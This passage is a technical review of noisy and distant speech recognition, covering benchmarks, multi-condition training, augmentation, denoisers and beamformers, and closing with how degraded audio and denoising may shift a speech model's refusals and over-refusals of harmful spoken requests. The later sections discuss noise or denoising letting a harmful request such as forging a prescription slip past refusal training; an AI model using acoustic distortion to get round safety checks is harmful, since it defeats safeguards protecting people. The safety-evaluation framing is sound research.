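CHiME-5 and CHiME-6 replaced read sentences with recordings of real dinner parties, and CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 made generalisation the main goal. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 systems from these two rounds. The systems had to handle very different recordings, which in CHiME-8 included dinner parties of over two hours with microphones around the home, one-to-one interviews, and six-minute office meetings with up to eight people. A system tuned to one room or one device would do badly on some of these recordings.

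Meetings are still much harder to recognise than clean read speech. In 2019, Rownicka and colleagues' baseline got 2.2% of words wrong on clean read news. Cornell and colleagues say that the best recognisers now match or beat people on several benchmarks with a single speaker close to the microphone. But on AMI, a collection of office meetings from 2005, they report that the best word error rate is still above about 20% when the system also has to work out who is speaking. The best systems on CHiME-8's office meetings reached about 11%.

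Distance from the microphone explains only part of this gap. Rownicka and colleagues also trained their baseline on distant recordings of the AMI meetings. It got 54.0% of words wrong with a single distant microphone and 38.3% with the speakers' headsets. Both sets of recordings capture the same speech, so the difference of almost 16 points comes from the acoustics. But even 38.3% is far above the figure for read news. Training on distant speech may explain some of that, and casual speech and interruptions probably explain much of the rest. Comparing refusals in quiet and noisy settings would similarly mix the effects of noise and wording if people also phrased their requests differently in each.

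The most visible current comparison is the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which covered 86 systems and 12 datasets by March 2026. The lowest average word error rate was 5.42% on English clips of up to 30 seconds and 7.32% on longer recordings. Whisper Large v3, which many speech language models build on, had rates of 7.44% and 11.2% respectively.

The leaderboard has fixed test sets, a common scoring procedure and many real recordings, but it is not a condition grid. It ranks systems by an average over audiobooks, meetings, earnings calls, parliamentary speeches and other sources. Users can also sort by a single dataset, but the datasets differ in speakers, topics and speaking style as well as acoustics. Users therefore can't tell from a high WER on meetings whether noise, echo or interruptions caused it.

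Researchers also can no longer be sure which tests are mismatched. The Aurora organisers chose the training data, so they knew which noises were new. Many current recognisers were trained on huge collections that outsiders cannot inspect. Srivastav and colleagues cannot guarantee that a system was never trained on the test recordings themselves. They use several datasets partly so that a suspiciously good score on one will stand out.

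Controlled comparisons are now mostly confined to smaller robustness suites, such as *Whisper-RIR-Mega* for reverberation and Billa's test with background babble. These suites let developers attribute errors to a particular distortion, but they rely on simulation, so they could miss effects such as the quiet talkers on the bus. A developer would need both simulated and real-world tests.

Cornell and colleagues also raise a doubt about WER itself. They had language models summarise the transcribed office meetings, and found that even some transcripts with a WER of over 50% led to summaries roughly as good as those from the best transcripts, which had a WER of around 11%. (Their version of WER also penalises words given to the wrong speaker.) Language models can evidently work around many recognition errors. That could help a model recognise a harmful request in a damaged transcript, but it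 could also help the model answer the request. A model that misses a point in a meeting may also pick it up when someone repeats it, whereas a short request may state it only once. Summary quality is therefore no better than WER as a substitute for refusal rate, and a grid meant to measure refusals would need to report them directly.

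## Training recognisers on many acoustic conditions

A grid of error rates shows which acoustic conditions a recogniser can't handle. The standard remedy is multi-condition training, in which the recogniser trains on speech from many conditions and learns which features of the sound still identify the words. The idea dates from the 1980s and usually works well, but it is less clear how closely the training conditions have to resemble the conditions of use.

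### From speaking styles to noise

The method began with changes in the speaker's voice. In *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, Lippmann, Martin and Paul describe a recogniser for people under stress or in loud noise, who are hard to record in advance. They used recordings of nine men saying 35 aircraft words, some of which sounded alike ("go", "no", "oh"). The ordinary recogniser learned each word from five normal recordings. The multi-style version also learned each word from five recordings, one each of normal, fast, clear and loud speech and one with the pitch of a question.

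The multi-style version cut the average error rate from 18.4% to 4.6% on the five styles in its training data. It also cut the rate from 20.7% to 9.8% on normal speech and six unfamiliar conditions, such as angry speech and speech during a demanding task. Both versions were trained on the same number of recordings, so the gain came from the variety of speaking styles.

Part of the explanation is that the recogniser described each feature of a word by an average and a variance. Features that changed with speaking style got larger variances, so the recogniser gave them less weight. This even helped with normal speech, though only in the later recording sessions. A few weeks after training, a recogniser trained on five varied recordings of a man recognised his normal speech better than one trained on five normal recordings from a single day.

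In one test condition, the speakers heard noise through earphones, so it changed how they spoke but didn't get into the recording. Later researchers put noise in the recordings. *Noise-resistant Feature Extraction and Model Training for Robust Speech Recognition*, from the research institute SRI, reports that training on noisy speech improved recognition, and that combining this with features designed to resist noise improved it more.

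Results on Aurora-2, the spoken-digit benchmark, show how the benefit depends on the noise level. Dai, Teng and colleagues (2016), in *An Adaptive Psychoacoustic Model for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the accuracy of one recogniser with standard features after each kind of training:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Trained on clean speech | Trained on many conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 99.4% | 99.1% |
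| 20 dB | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| 15 dB | 93.5% | 97.6% |
| 10 dB | 81.2% | 95.5% |
| 5 dB | 56.0% | 87.6% |
| 0 dB | 28.4% | 60.4% |
| −5 dB | 13.0% | 26.8% |

The gain is largest at 5 and 0 dB, about 32 percentage points. At 20 dB there is little to fix, and at −5 dB the noise covers so much of the speech that training can't recover it. Other remedies can still help after this training. When Dai and colleagues also normalised the average and variance of each feature, accuracy at 0 dB rose from 60.4% to 74.8%.

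### How to make a noisy training example

Recording people in hundreds of kitchens and cars is expensive, so developers usually make noisy speech from clean speech, which is called data augmentation. One common recipe is:

1. Draw a clean utterance x and its transcript.
2. Draw a room impulse response h, recorded or simulated, and convolve the speech with it. *Towards Data-efficient Modeling for Wake Word Spotting* (2020) uses this step to make close-up recordings sound distant.
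3. Draw a noise clip n of the same length and a target signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), scale the noise to reach that ratio, and add it.
4. Pass the mixture through a channel C, such as a microphone filter, a telephone band or a codec.
5. Pair the result with the original transcript, unchanged.

The finished example is

y = C(x ∗ h + g × n), with g = √(P_speech / (P_noise × 10^(SNR/10)))

The factor g is the same one researchers use to build noisy test sets, with the speech power measured after step 2. The channel comes last because a phone's codec compresses the speech and the noise together.

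The choice of rooms and noise recordings matters as much as the formula. *Speech Enhancement for Wake-Up-Word detection in Voice Assistants* (2021) simulates rooms between 2 by 2 and 4.5 by 5.5 metres, about the size of rooms in a home. It also convolves the television and music recordings with room responses, since a television echoes in a living room as a voice does. On every pass through the data, the system mixes each utterance with a new noise clip at a new SNR, so the model rarely gets the same mixture twice.

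The unchanged transcript is what teaches the model to ignore the noise. Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce

−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(tᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label tᵢ for recording xᵢ, and N is the number of recordings. With M altered copies of each recording, this becomes

−(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(tᵢ | xᵢⱼ)

*Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models* (Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is approximately the same as fitting the model's average response over the copies to the label, while penalising differences between the responses. The model therefore does best when it responds to all the copies in nearly the same way.

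They also explain that, without augmentation, a model can learn associations that hold in its training recordings but not elsewhere, such as a link between a certain sound and the low-frequency hum of one microphone. Altering the recordings at random breaks such links. But if the same few noises recur, a network may just learn to remove those noises, so Oglic and colleagues add fresh random noise to their echoing examples.

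### What neural networks learned from noisy speech

Around 2012, neural networks began to replace the older statistical recognisers, and it seemed possible that they would cope with noise without special training. Yu, Seltzer and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* on Aurora-4, a benchmark of noisy newspaper sentences. A network with seven hidden layers had an average word error rate of 30.6% when trained only on clean speech and 13.4% when trained on many conditions. An older type of recogniser had a rate of 23.6% after multi-condition training, so the network trained only on clean speech did worse than a much weaker model with better training data.

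The network's 13.4% error rate equalled the best published result at the time. The earlier system that achieved that result adapted to the speaker and the noise during the test, which took several passes over each recording. The network needed only one pass because it had done the equivalent work during training. It still got 20.0% of words wrong when noise was combined with a different microphone, compared with 5.6% on clean speech.

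Yu and colleagues also explain why networks tolerate small changes in the sound but not large ones. If the input to a layer changes by a small amount δ, its output changes by roughly

v(1 − v) × W × δ

where W stands for the layer's weights and v for its outputs, which lie between 0 and 1. The factor v(1 − v) is at most 0.25 and usually far smaller, because most outputs are close to 0 or 1. Most of the weights are also small. A small disturbance therefore tends to shrink as it passes through the layers. The approximation holds only near the training examples, so it offers no protection against a kind of sound that the network has never encountered.

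Yu and colleagues trained a network on 269 hours of spoken search queries with the full range of frequencies. Its word error rate was 27.5% on similar recordings but 53.5% when they removed everything above 4,000 Hz, which left telephone-quality speech. They then removed the same frequencies from 197 of the training hours and trained the network again. The error rate on telephone-quality recordings fell to 29.3%, and on full-range recordings it rose only to 28.3%, even though the network now had about a quarter as much full-range speech to train on.

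They compared the network's internal responses to full-range and narrow copies of the same speech. At the output, the KL divergence, which measures disagreement, fell from 2.03 to 0.22 after mixed training (0 would mean identical predictions). The network had learned to ignore the missing frequencies. A recogniser's encoder can thus learn to give nearly the same output for clean and degraded speech, and the case against noisy safety training depends on this. But the network did so only after training on that kind of degradation.

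### Does the training noise have to match?

A developer can't record every kitchen and bus, so it matters whether a recogniser can handle places missing from its training data. In *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) tested this with CHiME-3's tablet recordings from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and street junctions.

They trained one network on each environment alone, and one on each set of three. For comparison, they trained networks on random mixtures of all four environments with about the same amount of data. The table shows the WER on real recordings from the final test.

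| Test environment | Trained there only | Mixture of all four, same amount of data | Trained on the other three only | Mixture of all four, same amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 45.6% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Café | 23.2% | 23.5% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Pedestrian area | 17.5% | 17.9% | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| Street junction | 16.1% | 15.5% | 12.9% | 12.4% |

Training only on noise from the test environment helped surprisingly little. In the café and the pedestrian area, it beat training on a mixture of the same size by less than half a percentage point. On the bus it was five points worse than the mixture, and even training only on street junctions gave a better result there (40.3%). Vincent and colleagues mention the usual explanation, that more varied data stops a network from fitting its training examples too closely, but found that it didn't account for all their results.

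In every environment, networks trained on the other three did better than networks trained only on that one, but they also had three times as much data, so this comparison is less clean. The last two columns are a fairer test of how much an unfamiliar environment increases error. Leaving the test environment out of training added 2.8 points on the bus, 1.5 in the café, 2.2 in the pedestrian area and 0.5 at the junction.

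Vincent and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the choice of training environments "barely affects" performance, especially when there are several. They call the losses in environments other than the bus statistically insignificant, but their test compared the worst network in each environment with the second worst. In the café and the pedestrian area, the second worst had also been trained without one of the environments. Leaving out the pedestrian area raised errors there by 16% compared with training on the full mixture. Leaving out the café raised them nearly as much, so an exact match probably matters less than having some similar noise.

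Developers would benefit from knowing in advance which noises are similar enough that training on one prepares a recogniser for another. Vincent and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each noise recording and measured how well that model described the other recordings. They found no meaningful relationship between this measure and the error rates. For now, the reliable way to find out is to train the recogniser on one noise and test it on the other.

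The choice of training microphone mattered even less. The tablet had six microphones, with frequency responses that differed by up to 5 dB. Vincent and colleagues trained a network on each one and tested it on all six. When tested on the first microphone, for example, the six networks had WERs between 21.3% and 25.0%. In the final test, the network trained on the microphone at the back of the tablet, which picked up the least speech relative to noise, did best on five of the six. All six microphones were of the same make and type, so these results are weak evidence about cheap headsets or telephones. The number of microphones mattered much more, with a WER of 11.3% for five and 22.8% for one.

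The third mismatch was between simulated and real recordings. When one CHiME-3 team removed the real recordings from its training data and kept the simulated ones, its errors on the real test rose by only 4%. Most of that increase came from having less data. That team and one other also improved their results on real speech by simulating more noise levels.

Simulation failed when it left out something that affected how well a method worked. The simulated speech had no echoes, so it reached the microphones from exactly one direction. One method of combining microphones depends on this, and it cut the WER from 18.7% to 10.8% on simulated recordings but only from 18.7% to 18.2% on real ones. For one neural noise remover, adding simulated examples to the real training recordings raised the WER on real speech from 22.2% to 26.3%. Much of this increase arose because the simulated examples had cleaner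 targets for the network to imitate than the real ones did. When Vincent and colleagues estimated the targets in the same way for both, the WER with simulated examples fell to 23.9%.

### When the distortion is of a new kind

The CHiME-3 experiments varied the noise but not the kind of distortion. Every environment added noise to speech from someone holding a tablet 20 to 50 centimetres away. Mitra and Franco (2017) studied a harder case in *Leveraging Deep Neural Network Activation Entropy to Cope with Unseen Data*. They trained a network on Aurora-4's noises and microphones, then tested it on real echoing speech from the REVERB challenge.

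The network had an average WER of 9.2% on Aurora-4 and 46.9% on the echoing speech. After Mitra and Franco added REVERB's training data, which had simulated echoes, WER on the echoing speech fell to 21.2%. WER on Aurora-4 also fell slightly, to 8.8%, although its test has no echoes. Training with six noises and many microphones had therefore done little to prepare the network for echoes.

The echo may not explain the whole gap. REVERB's training speech comes from a British corpus and Aurora-4's from an American one, so the added data also introduced a new accent. The gain was larger on simulated echoes, where the WER dropped from 37.8% to 10.0%, probably because the added training data was simulated too.

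Mitra and Franco also tried to adapt the network without transcripts of echoing speech. The network transcribed the new recordings itself, and they kept the recordings on which its internal activity looked most orderly, which they took as a sign that the transcripts were reliable. After four rounds of training on its own transcripts, the network reached a WER of 31.0%, closing about 60% of the gap.

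Simulating the new distortion doesn't always work this well. Tang, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Enhancement, Augmentation, and Autoencoder Methods for Domain Adaptation*, used the AMI office meetings, which have simultaneous recordings from headsets and a distant microphone:

| Training data | WER on headset speech | WER on distant speech |
|---|---|---|
| Headset | 27.4% | 70.3% |
| Headset and simulated echoes | 28.7% | 63.3% |
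| Distant | 39.2% | 46.6% |
| Headset and real distant speech | 27.2% | 45.3% |

The simulated echoes produced a change of only 7 points, compared with 25 for real distant speech. Tang and colleagues infer that echo may not be the main problem with the distant recordings, which could also suffer from noise or low volume. Their simulation may partly explain the gap, because two thirds of its 600 virtual rooms were 10 to 50 metres long and wide, far larger than most meeting rooms, and it added no noise.

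The last two rows support training on varied recordings. Adding headset recordings improved the results on distant speech too, so the best training data for the distant microphone included recordings from another microphone.

A recogniser trained on several noises can usually handle another noise with a modest loss of accuracy, but it may do badly on echoes or a narrow telephone band if its training data had none. Developers therefore need to cover the different kinds of distortion before they cover specific cafés and microphones.

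### Masks, virtual rooms and very large collections

*SpecAugment*, by Park, Chan and colleagues at Google (2019), describes a way to augment training data without noise recordings. The method alters the spectral features that many recognisers take as input. For each training example, the software blanks out a random block of neighbouring frequency bands and a random stretch of time. It can also stretch or squeeze the example slightly in time. The transcript stays the same, so the network has to identify the words from what is left.

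Masking blanks out frequencies, which resembles the effect of a telephone line, or stretches of time, which resembles lost packets. Because it only removes sound, it can't reproduce the way noise raises the energy in quiet bands or echoes smear one sound into the next, so it supplements training with added noise and simulated rooms. *Mask scalar prediction for improving robust automatic speech recognition* (2022) combines these methods. Its training set has 50,800 hours of speech in simulated rooms, many with a second talker in the background, with masking also applied. Its tests include speech and noise recorded in a real room, with a type of noise absent from training.

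Home speakers made virtual rooms a standard training tool, because users often talk to them from across a room and no company had enough recordings of such speech before the products existed. For Google Home, Kim, Misra and colleagues (2017) built a simulator that gave each training example a new room configuration, drawn from millions. The configurations varied in room size, reverberation time, noise level, and the positions of the person speaking and the microphones. They reported large improvements on both simulated speech and speech re-recorded in real rooms.

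In 2022, Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts. At first they used no augmentation and relied on the variety of microphones, rooms and speakers in such a large collection. They compared Whisper with a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. Both got 2.7% of words wrong on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On a range of other English test sets, Whisper's error rate averaged 12.8% and the other recogniser's averaged 29.3%.

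They also added pub noise to LibriSpeech recordings. Many recognisers trained on LibriSpeech beat Whisper when the noise was faint, but all did worse once the SNR fell below 10 dB. Large-scale training had thus given Whisper much of the robustness that designed augmentation is meant to provide. Augmentation was still useful, though, and OpenAI added SpecAugment when it trained the second version of the large model.

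Recent developers have continued in this direction. NVIDIA trained Parakeet-TDT 0.6B v2, released in 2025, on about 120,000 hours of English, most of it transcribed by other recognisers. Its model card reports an average WER of about 6% on public benchmarks and about 8% after adding noise at an SNR of 5 dB. Converting the audio to telephone quality raised WER by less than half a percentage point, whereas such conversion had nearly doubled the errors of Yu and colleagues' full-range network. Alibaba reports training the audio encoder of Qwen3-Omni, a speech language model from 2025, on 20 million hours of audio.

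One disadvantage of collecting millions of hours of audio from the internet, rather than simulating rooms and noise, is that the developer doesn't know exactly which conditions the model has trained on. The audio probably covers many conditions, but common ones will far outnumber rare ones.

### What the extra conditions cost

Noisy training data can make a recogniser slightly worse on clean speech. In Dai and colleagues' results, accuracy without noise fell from 99.36% to 99.11%. This small drop meant about 40% more errors, because so few words were wrong to begin with. In Tang and colleagues' results, training with simulated echoes raised the error rate on headset speech by 1.3 points, while training with real distant recordings did not raise it. How much worse the recogniser gets seems to depend on the quality of the extra data and on the model's capacity to learn it.

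Model capacity matters because one network has to learn how the same words sound in many acoustic conditions. Tang and colleagues note that a single model can cover several conditions if it is large enough, but that training time grows in proportion to the data. The 2026 test of Whisper models on reverberant speech is consistent with a benefit from size. The largest model, Whisper-large-v3, lost much less accuracy than the smallest, but it also had more training data, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone. A small recogniser that runs on a phone may need a narrower range of training conditions than a large one on a server.

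Adding more conditions also doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. *Domain Robust Feature Extraction for Rapid Low Resource ASR Development* (2018) made three altered copies of each recording, using real room responses from seven collections and noise at 0 to 20 dB. It then tested recognisers on a different type of speech from their training data. A recogniser trained on broadcast news made 15% fewer errors on scripted speech, but the other combinations hardly improved. The paper suggests that they hardly improved because the rooms and noises weren't chosen to resemble the test.

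Oglic and colleagues point out that nobody can list every noise at every level. They tried to avoid this problem by generating all their noise in software, without any recordings of real noise. The software filtered random noise into different frequency bands, removed parts of the speech spectrum and simulated a few rooms. On Aurora-4, the results were competitive with those from training on the noises used in the test. This is encouraging for unfamiliar noise, though the noise in Aurora-4 is itself added artificially.

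Training at very low signal-to-noise ratios carries a further risk. The training transcript includes even the words that noise has covered completely, so the model learns to guess them from the rest of the sentence. This usually lowers the WER, because the most likely word is usually right. But if noise covers the end of "forge" in "help me forge a prescription", the model may well write a more common word, and its output won't show that the word was a guess.

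## Cleaning the sound before the model hears it

Multi-condition training adapts the recogniser to distorted sound. The main alternative is to remove noise and echo before the sound reaches the recogniser. This would be convenient for voice AI, since a developer could put a denoiser in front of a finished model without retraining it. But each cleaning method removes only some distortions, and many also damage the speech.

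### Removing noise and fixed channels

Spectral subtraction reduces the noise in recorded speech. It measures the noise's average power at each frequency during a pause in speech, subtracts that from every later frame, and replaces negative results with zero or a small positive value. It then rebuilds the waveform using the phase (the timing of each wave) from the noisy recording.

Subtracting the average noise works for a steady hum but not for changing noise. Suppose the average noise and the final consonant of "forge" each have one unit of power. If the noise drops to 0.3 units during the consonant, the total is 1.3, and subtracting the average leaves only 0.3, so most of the consonant disappears. If the noise jumps to 1.8 units during a pause, 0.8 units remain as a brief false tone, which engineers call musical noise.

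Wiener filtering turns down each frequency according to its estimated signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), so it also needs a good noise estimate. *Deep Learning for Environmentally Robust Speech Recognition* (Zhang, Geiger and colleagues, 2017) reports that such methods often fail to track changing noise. Subtraction also ignores whether the speech and noise waves reinforce or cancel each other. Li and colleagues give this as one reason enhancement gets worse at around 0 dB SNR.

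Cepstral mean normalisation is the usual name for removing a fixed channel by subtracting each feature's average over the utterance. (Cepstral features are fixed weighted sums of the log band energies, so the argument for one band also applies to them.) Without noise, the distortion equation for frame t is y_t = x_t + h, and its average is ȳ = x̄ + h. Subtracting one from the other cancels h:

y_t − ȳ = (x_t + h) − (x̄ + h) = x_t − x̄

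Noise adds the term r_t = ln(1 + exp(n − x_t − h)) to each frame, so subtraction leaves

y_t − ȳ = x_t − x̄ + r_t − r̄

Noise raises quiet sounds more than loud ones, so subtracting the average of r_t doesn't cancel it. Without noise, subtracting the average turns sounds at 30 and 40 dB into −5 and +5 dB. Noise at 40 dB shrinks the gap between them to 2.6 dB, so they become −1.3 and +1.3 dB instead. Normalising the variance as well would stretch them back to −5 and +5 dB, but it would stretch the random variation in the noise by the same factor.

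### Adjusting the model to the noise

Model compensation leaves the sound alone and changes what the recogniser expects. Older recognisers stored an average μ_x and a variance σ_x² for each clean sound. The system estimates the noise and the channel from the current recording, then calculates where each sound will end up:

μ_y ≈ μ_x + μ_h + ln(1 + exp(μ_n − μ_x − μ_h))

The equation describes a curve, which makes the new variance hard to calculate. The vector Taylor series method replaces the curve near each average with a straight line of slope G = 1 / (1 + exp(μ_n − μ_x − μ_h)). The variance is then about G²σ_x² + (1 − G)²σ_n². In the example above, G is 0.09 for the quieter sound and 0.5 for the louder one, so the recogniser treats the quieter sound as mostly noise.

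The method needs only a few estimates, so it can adapt to an unfamiliar noise from one recording. Li and colleagues say that adjusting the model is typically more accurate than cleaning the features, but needs much more computation. Adjusting the model also depends on good noise estimates. The main obstacle today is that a neural encoder has no stored average for each sound that the method could shift.

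### Removing echoes

Dereverberation takes in echoing speech and tries to keep only the direct sound and the early reflections. One common approach predicts the late echoes in each frame from earlier frames and subtracts them:

X̂(t) = Y(t) − g₁Y(t−D) − g₂Y(t−D−1) − …

The software estimates the weights g from the recording. It uses a delay of D frames to skip the most recent frames, because they contain early reflections and parts of the same speech sound. The method does worse when the speaker moves, when noise hides the echoes, or when the recording is too short to estimate the weights.

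A neural network can also learn to remove echoes. Tang and colleagues trained one on simulated echoes and put it in front of a recogniser trained only on headset speech. The word error rate (WER) on simulated echoes fell from 59.3% to 53.1%, while training the recogniser on such echoes lowered it to 43.7%. On real distant speech, the network barely changed the WER (70.3% before and 70.0% after).

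A second network, trained on paired headset and distant recordings, cut the WER on real distant speech to 54.2%. Training the recogniser on both kinds of recording gave a lower WER of 45.3%, but the network could be trained without transcripts and left the recogniser unchanged.

### Why cleaner speech can cause more errors

Many newer denoisers predict a mask, a set of numbers that sets how much of the sound to keep at each frequency in each frame. Chen, Subramanian and colleagues tested a mask on speech from a single microphone in *Building state-of-the-art distant speech recognition using the CHiME-4 challenge* (2018). The mask improved all four of their sound-quality measures but raised the word error rate on real recordings from 12.9% to 22.5%.

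The likely reasons are that the mask removes some quiet speech along with the noise, and that it creates artefacts, such as sudden gaps, that the recogniser was not trained on. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that artefacts caused most of the damage. After they added enhanced speech to the training data and used a better language model, the WER was 13.6% with the mask, compared with 11.4% for the same language model without it. The remaining gap may come from speech that the mask removed. A developer who puts a denoiser in front of a finished model does not retrain the model on the denoised speech.

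Speech that sounds better isn't always easier for people to understand, either. In a listening experiment reported in *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), recognisers trained on large amounts of noisy speech matched human recognition of enhanced speech more closely than simpler recognisers did. So when enhancement causes errors in a modern recogniser, it may cause errors for people too.

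Some recognisers benefit more from speech enhancement than others. Huo, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition*, raised each mask value to a power α between 0 (no denoising) and 1 (full denoising). For wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that did badly in noise, the word error rate (WER) fell from 17.1% to 10.2% at α = 0.85. For Whisper, it fell from 6.4% to 5.6% at α = 0.25 but rose to 6.5% at full strength. They also ran Whisper on speech from six denoisers. All six improved the quality scores, but only one reduced the WER.

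Some earlier evidence was more favourable. Zhang, Geiger and colleagues cite a test on CHiME-2, a benchmark of speech in living-room noise, in which improvements in sound quality correlated strongly with improvements in recognition (0.84 with one channel). Recognisers at the time made many more errors in noise, so cleaning the sound could probably help them more.

### Why several microphones are different

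A beamformer combines recordings from several microphones into one. Speech reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, so a simple beamformer shifts the recordings until the speech lines up, then adds them. With six microphones, the speech has 36 times the power it has in a single recording. Noise that is unrelated between microphones has only six times the power, so the SNR improves by a factor of six, or 7.8 dB. Real noise is partly related between nearby microphones, which reduces the improvement.

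A mask changes from frame to frame, but many beamformers use the same weights for a whole utterance, so they affect the speech much like a fixed channel, which recognisers handle well. Chen and colleagues' six-microphone results fit this explanation. With the same beamformer, a better acoustic model (the part of the recogniser that identifies speech sounds) cut the WER from 10.3% to 6.8%. A better beamformer then cut it to 4.0%, although it scored worse on one measure of distortion. That measure may penalise a fixed change in tone that the recogniser can ignore.

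Pang and Zhu's *Noise-Robust ASR for the third 'CHiME' Challenge* (2015) also tested the two parts separately. Its front end combined a beamformer with masks based on agreement between the microphones.

| System on CHiME-3 | WER, simulated test | WER, real test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no enhancement | 21.6% | 33.2% |
| Baseline with the official beamformer | 10.6% | 37.4% |
| New front end only | 11.5% | 24.6% |
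| New acoustic model only | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Full system, with a new language model | 6.1% | 14.3% |

On real speech, the new front end and the new acoustic model each helped considerably, and the full system did better than either. But the official beamformer increased errors on real speech, even though it halved them on simulated speech. A beamformer may point in the wrong direction, or fail because the microphones differ. It also needs the signal from every microphone, and a phone call usually carries only one channel.

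### RSA-Bench and the denoising paradox

*RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent tests on speech language models. It added one to four background sounds to clean recordings, in four scenes, and tested 11 models, including Qwen3-Omni-Flash, Phi-4-multimodal and GPT-4o-mini-audio. Its more than 100,000 samples covered six tasks: transcribing speech, identifying the speaker's gender, identifying the speaker's emotion, solving spoken maths problems, answering questions about a spoken passage, and following spoken instructions.

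The table averages the scores of all 11 models on three of the tasks, with three background sounds.

| Scene | Background sounds | Maths | Passage questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 66.7 | 82.1 | 65.5 |
| Classroom | clock, coughing, typing, drinking | 40.1 | 80.6 | 56.2 |
| Pasture | cows, dogs, hens, sheep | 21.7 | 77.6 | 47.6 |
| Extreme weather | rain, wind, thunder, wind chimes | 12.6 | 75.9 | 41.5 |
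| Outdoors | children playing, birds, stream, footsteps | 6.4 | 71.9 | 30.7 |

Adding four outdoor sounds to the audio cut Qwen3-Omni's maths score from 91% to 5%, but its accuracy at identifying gender fell only from 96% to 89%. *RSA-Bench* concludes that noise harms reasoning more than perception. But a maths problem is unanswerable if the model mishears one number, whereas a long passage offers more context, so mishearing could explain much of the difference. A short harmful request that depends on one word is probably more like the maths problem.

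*RSA-Bench* attributes the poor outdoor results to voice-like sounds, such as children's laughter, which share many frequencies with speech. With three background sounds, Qwen3-Omni's word error rate (WER) was 4.8% in the classroom and 260% outdoors. WERs this high arise when models stop transcribing and produce something else. When given the line "why fades the lotus of the water", one model explained the metaphor instead of transcribing it.

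The comparison between scenes is less certain because the noise levels are unclear. The paper derives a factor that would make each noise as strong as the speech, but then reports fixing this factor at 1. If every noise matched the speech, the SNR was 0 dB with one noise and about −6 dB with four. If the noises kept their original volume, the outdoor sounds may simply have been louder.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues then tried four denoisers on three of the models in the pasture and classroom settings. Denoising raised the word error rate in 95 of 96 comparisons. For Qwen2-Audio with four classroom sounds, the rate rose from 14.6% to between 30.6% and 55.7%, depending on the denoiser. Instruction-following scores improved in only 13 of 96 comparisons.

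Seven of those 13 improvements came from one model, Step-Audio-2-mini, in the classroom. At all four noise levels, the neural denoiser DeepFilterNet improved the model's instruction following but also raised its WER. One of these instruction-following scores, 62.6, was higher than the model's score on clean speech, 58.2, so part of the gain may be chance. The benchmark didn't test denoising outdoors, where the models most needed it.

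### Other recent tests

*When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) found even more consistent harm. The team tested four recognisers, including Whisper and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 500 mock medical consultations, each in its original form and with nine kinds of added noise. Denoising with MetricGAN+ increased errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and recording condition. With background noise at 10 dB, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. Even on the original recordings, it added 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points to the error rates. But these results cover only one denoiser, which was the second worst of six for Whisper in Huo and colleagues' comparison.

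Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) report in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* that Meta's SAM-Audio also increased Whisper's errors in every test. But several of their word error rates were above 100% before any denoising, which suggests a problem with the set-up. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) reports partly different results. In tests on a recogniser that first converts speech into a fixed set of sound units, one denoiser consistently reduced errors, while another sometimes increased them.

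In *SEE*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied the internal vectors of three speech language models. They found directions that respond to pure noise but not to clean audio, and measured how strongly each recording activated them. Denoised recordings generally activated these directions more than the original noisy ones did. Denoising also changed some answers when there was no noise to remove. On questions about speech, the models' answers after denoising agreed with their answers to the untouched audio between 90% and 97% of the time.

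Their method removes these noise directions inside the model, and it beat the denoisers by 6.7% on average. Most of that advantage may come from doing less damage than the denoisers do. On questions about music in heavy noise, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 77% with the method, 76% with no cleaning, and 67% to 72% with the four denoisers.

### A denoiser in front of a safety-trained model

Nobody appears to have published refusal rates for the same spoken requests with and without a denoiser, and *RSA-Bench* has no refusal task. A denoiser might increase refusals by making a harmful word clearer. It might also reduce them by removing the end of "forge" so that the request sounds harmless, or by adding artefacts that leave every word intelligible but make the request less like those the model learned to refuse.

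Tests of general helpfulness wouldn't settle this. A model that follows instructions better after denoising, as Step-Audio-2-mini did, may also follow harmful ones better.

Denoising could also increase over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* (2026) pairs harmful-sounding speech with background sounds that make the request harmless. A denoiser that removed those sounds would remove the evidence that the request was harmless. An enhancer that keeps the sounds the task requires might avoid this problem. *Long-Term Memory-Guided Enhancement for Target Perception in Audio-Language Models* (2026) lists this approach among recent alternatives to ordinary denoising.

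Chondhekar and colleagues note that operating systems often apply noise suppression or echo cancellation by default before an application receives the sound, so developers may be using a denoiser they didn't choose. They should find out what processing users' devices apply, and measure refusals and over-refusals on the same recordings with it on and off. If the processing does harm, Huo and colleagues' results suggest trying a weaker setting before abandoning denoising.

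## How refusals change when speech is degraded

When a developer tests a model with harmful requests over a noisy line, a low rate of compliance is hard to interpret. The model may still be declining what it should, or it may just be unable to make out the words. A model that mishears a request for help with a forgery can't help with the forgery, even if it would have complied with a clear request.

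### Separating hearing from judgement

Writing harmful compliance as a product separates the two explanations:

P(harmful compliance) = P(understood) × P(complies | understood)

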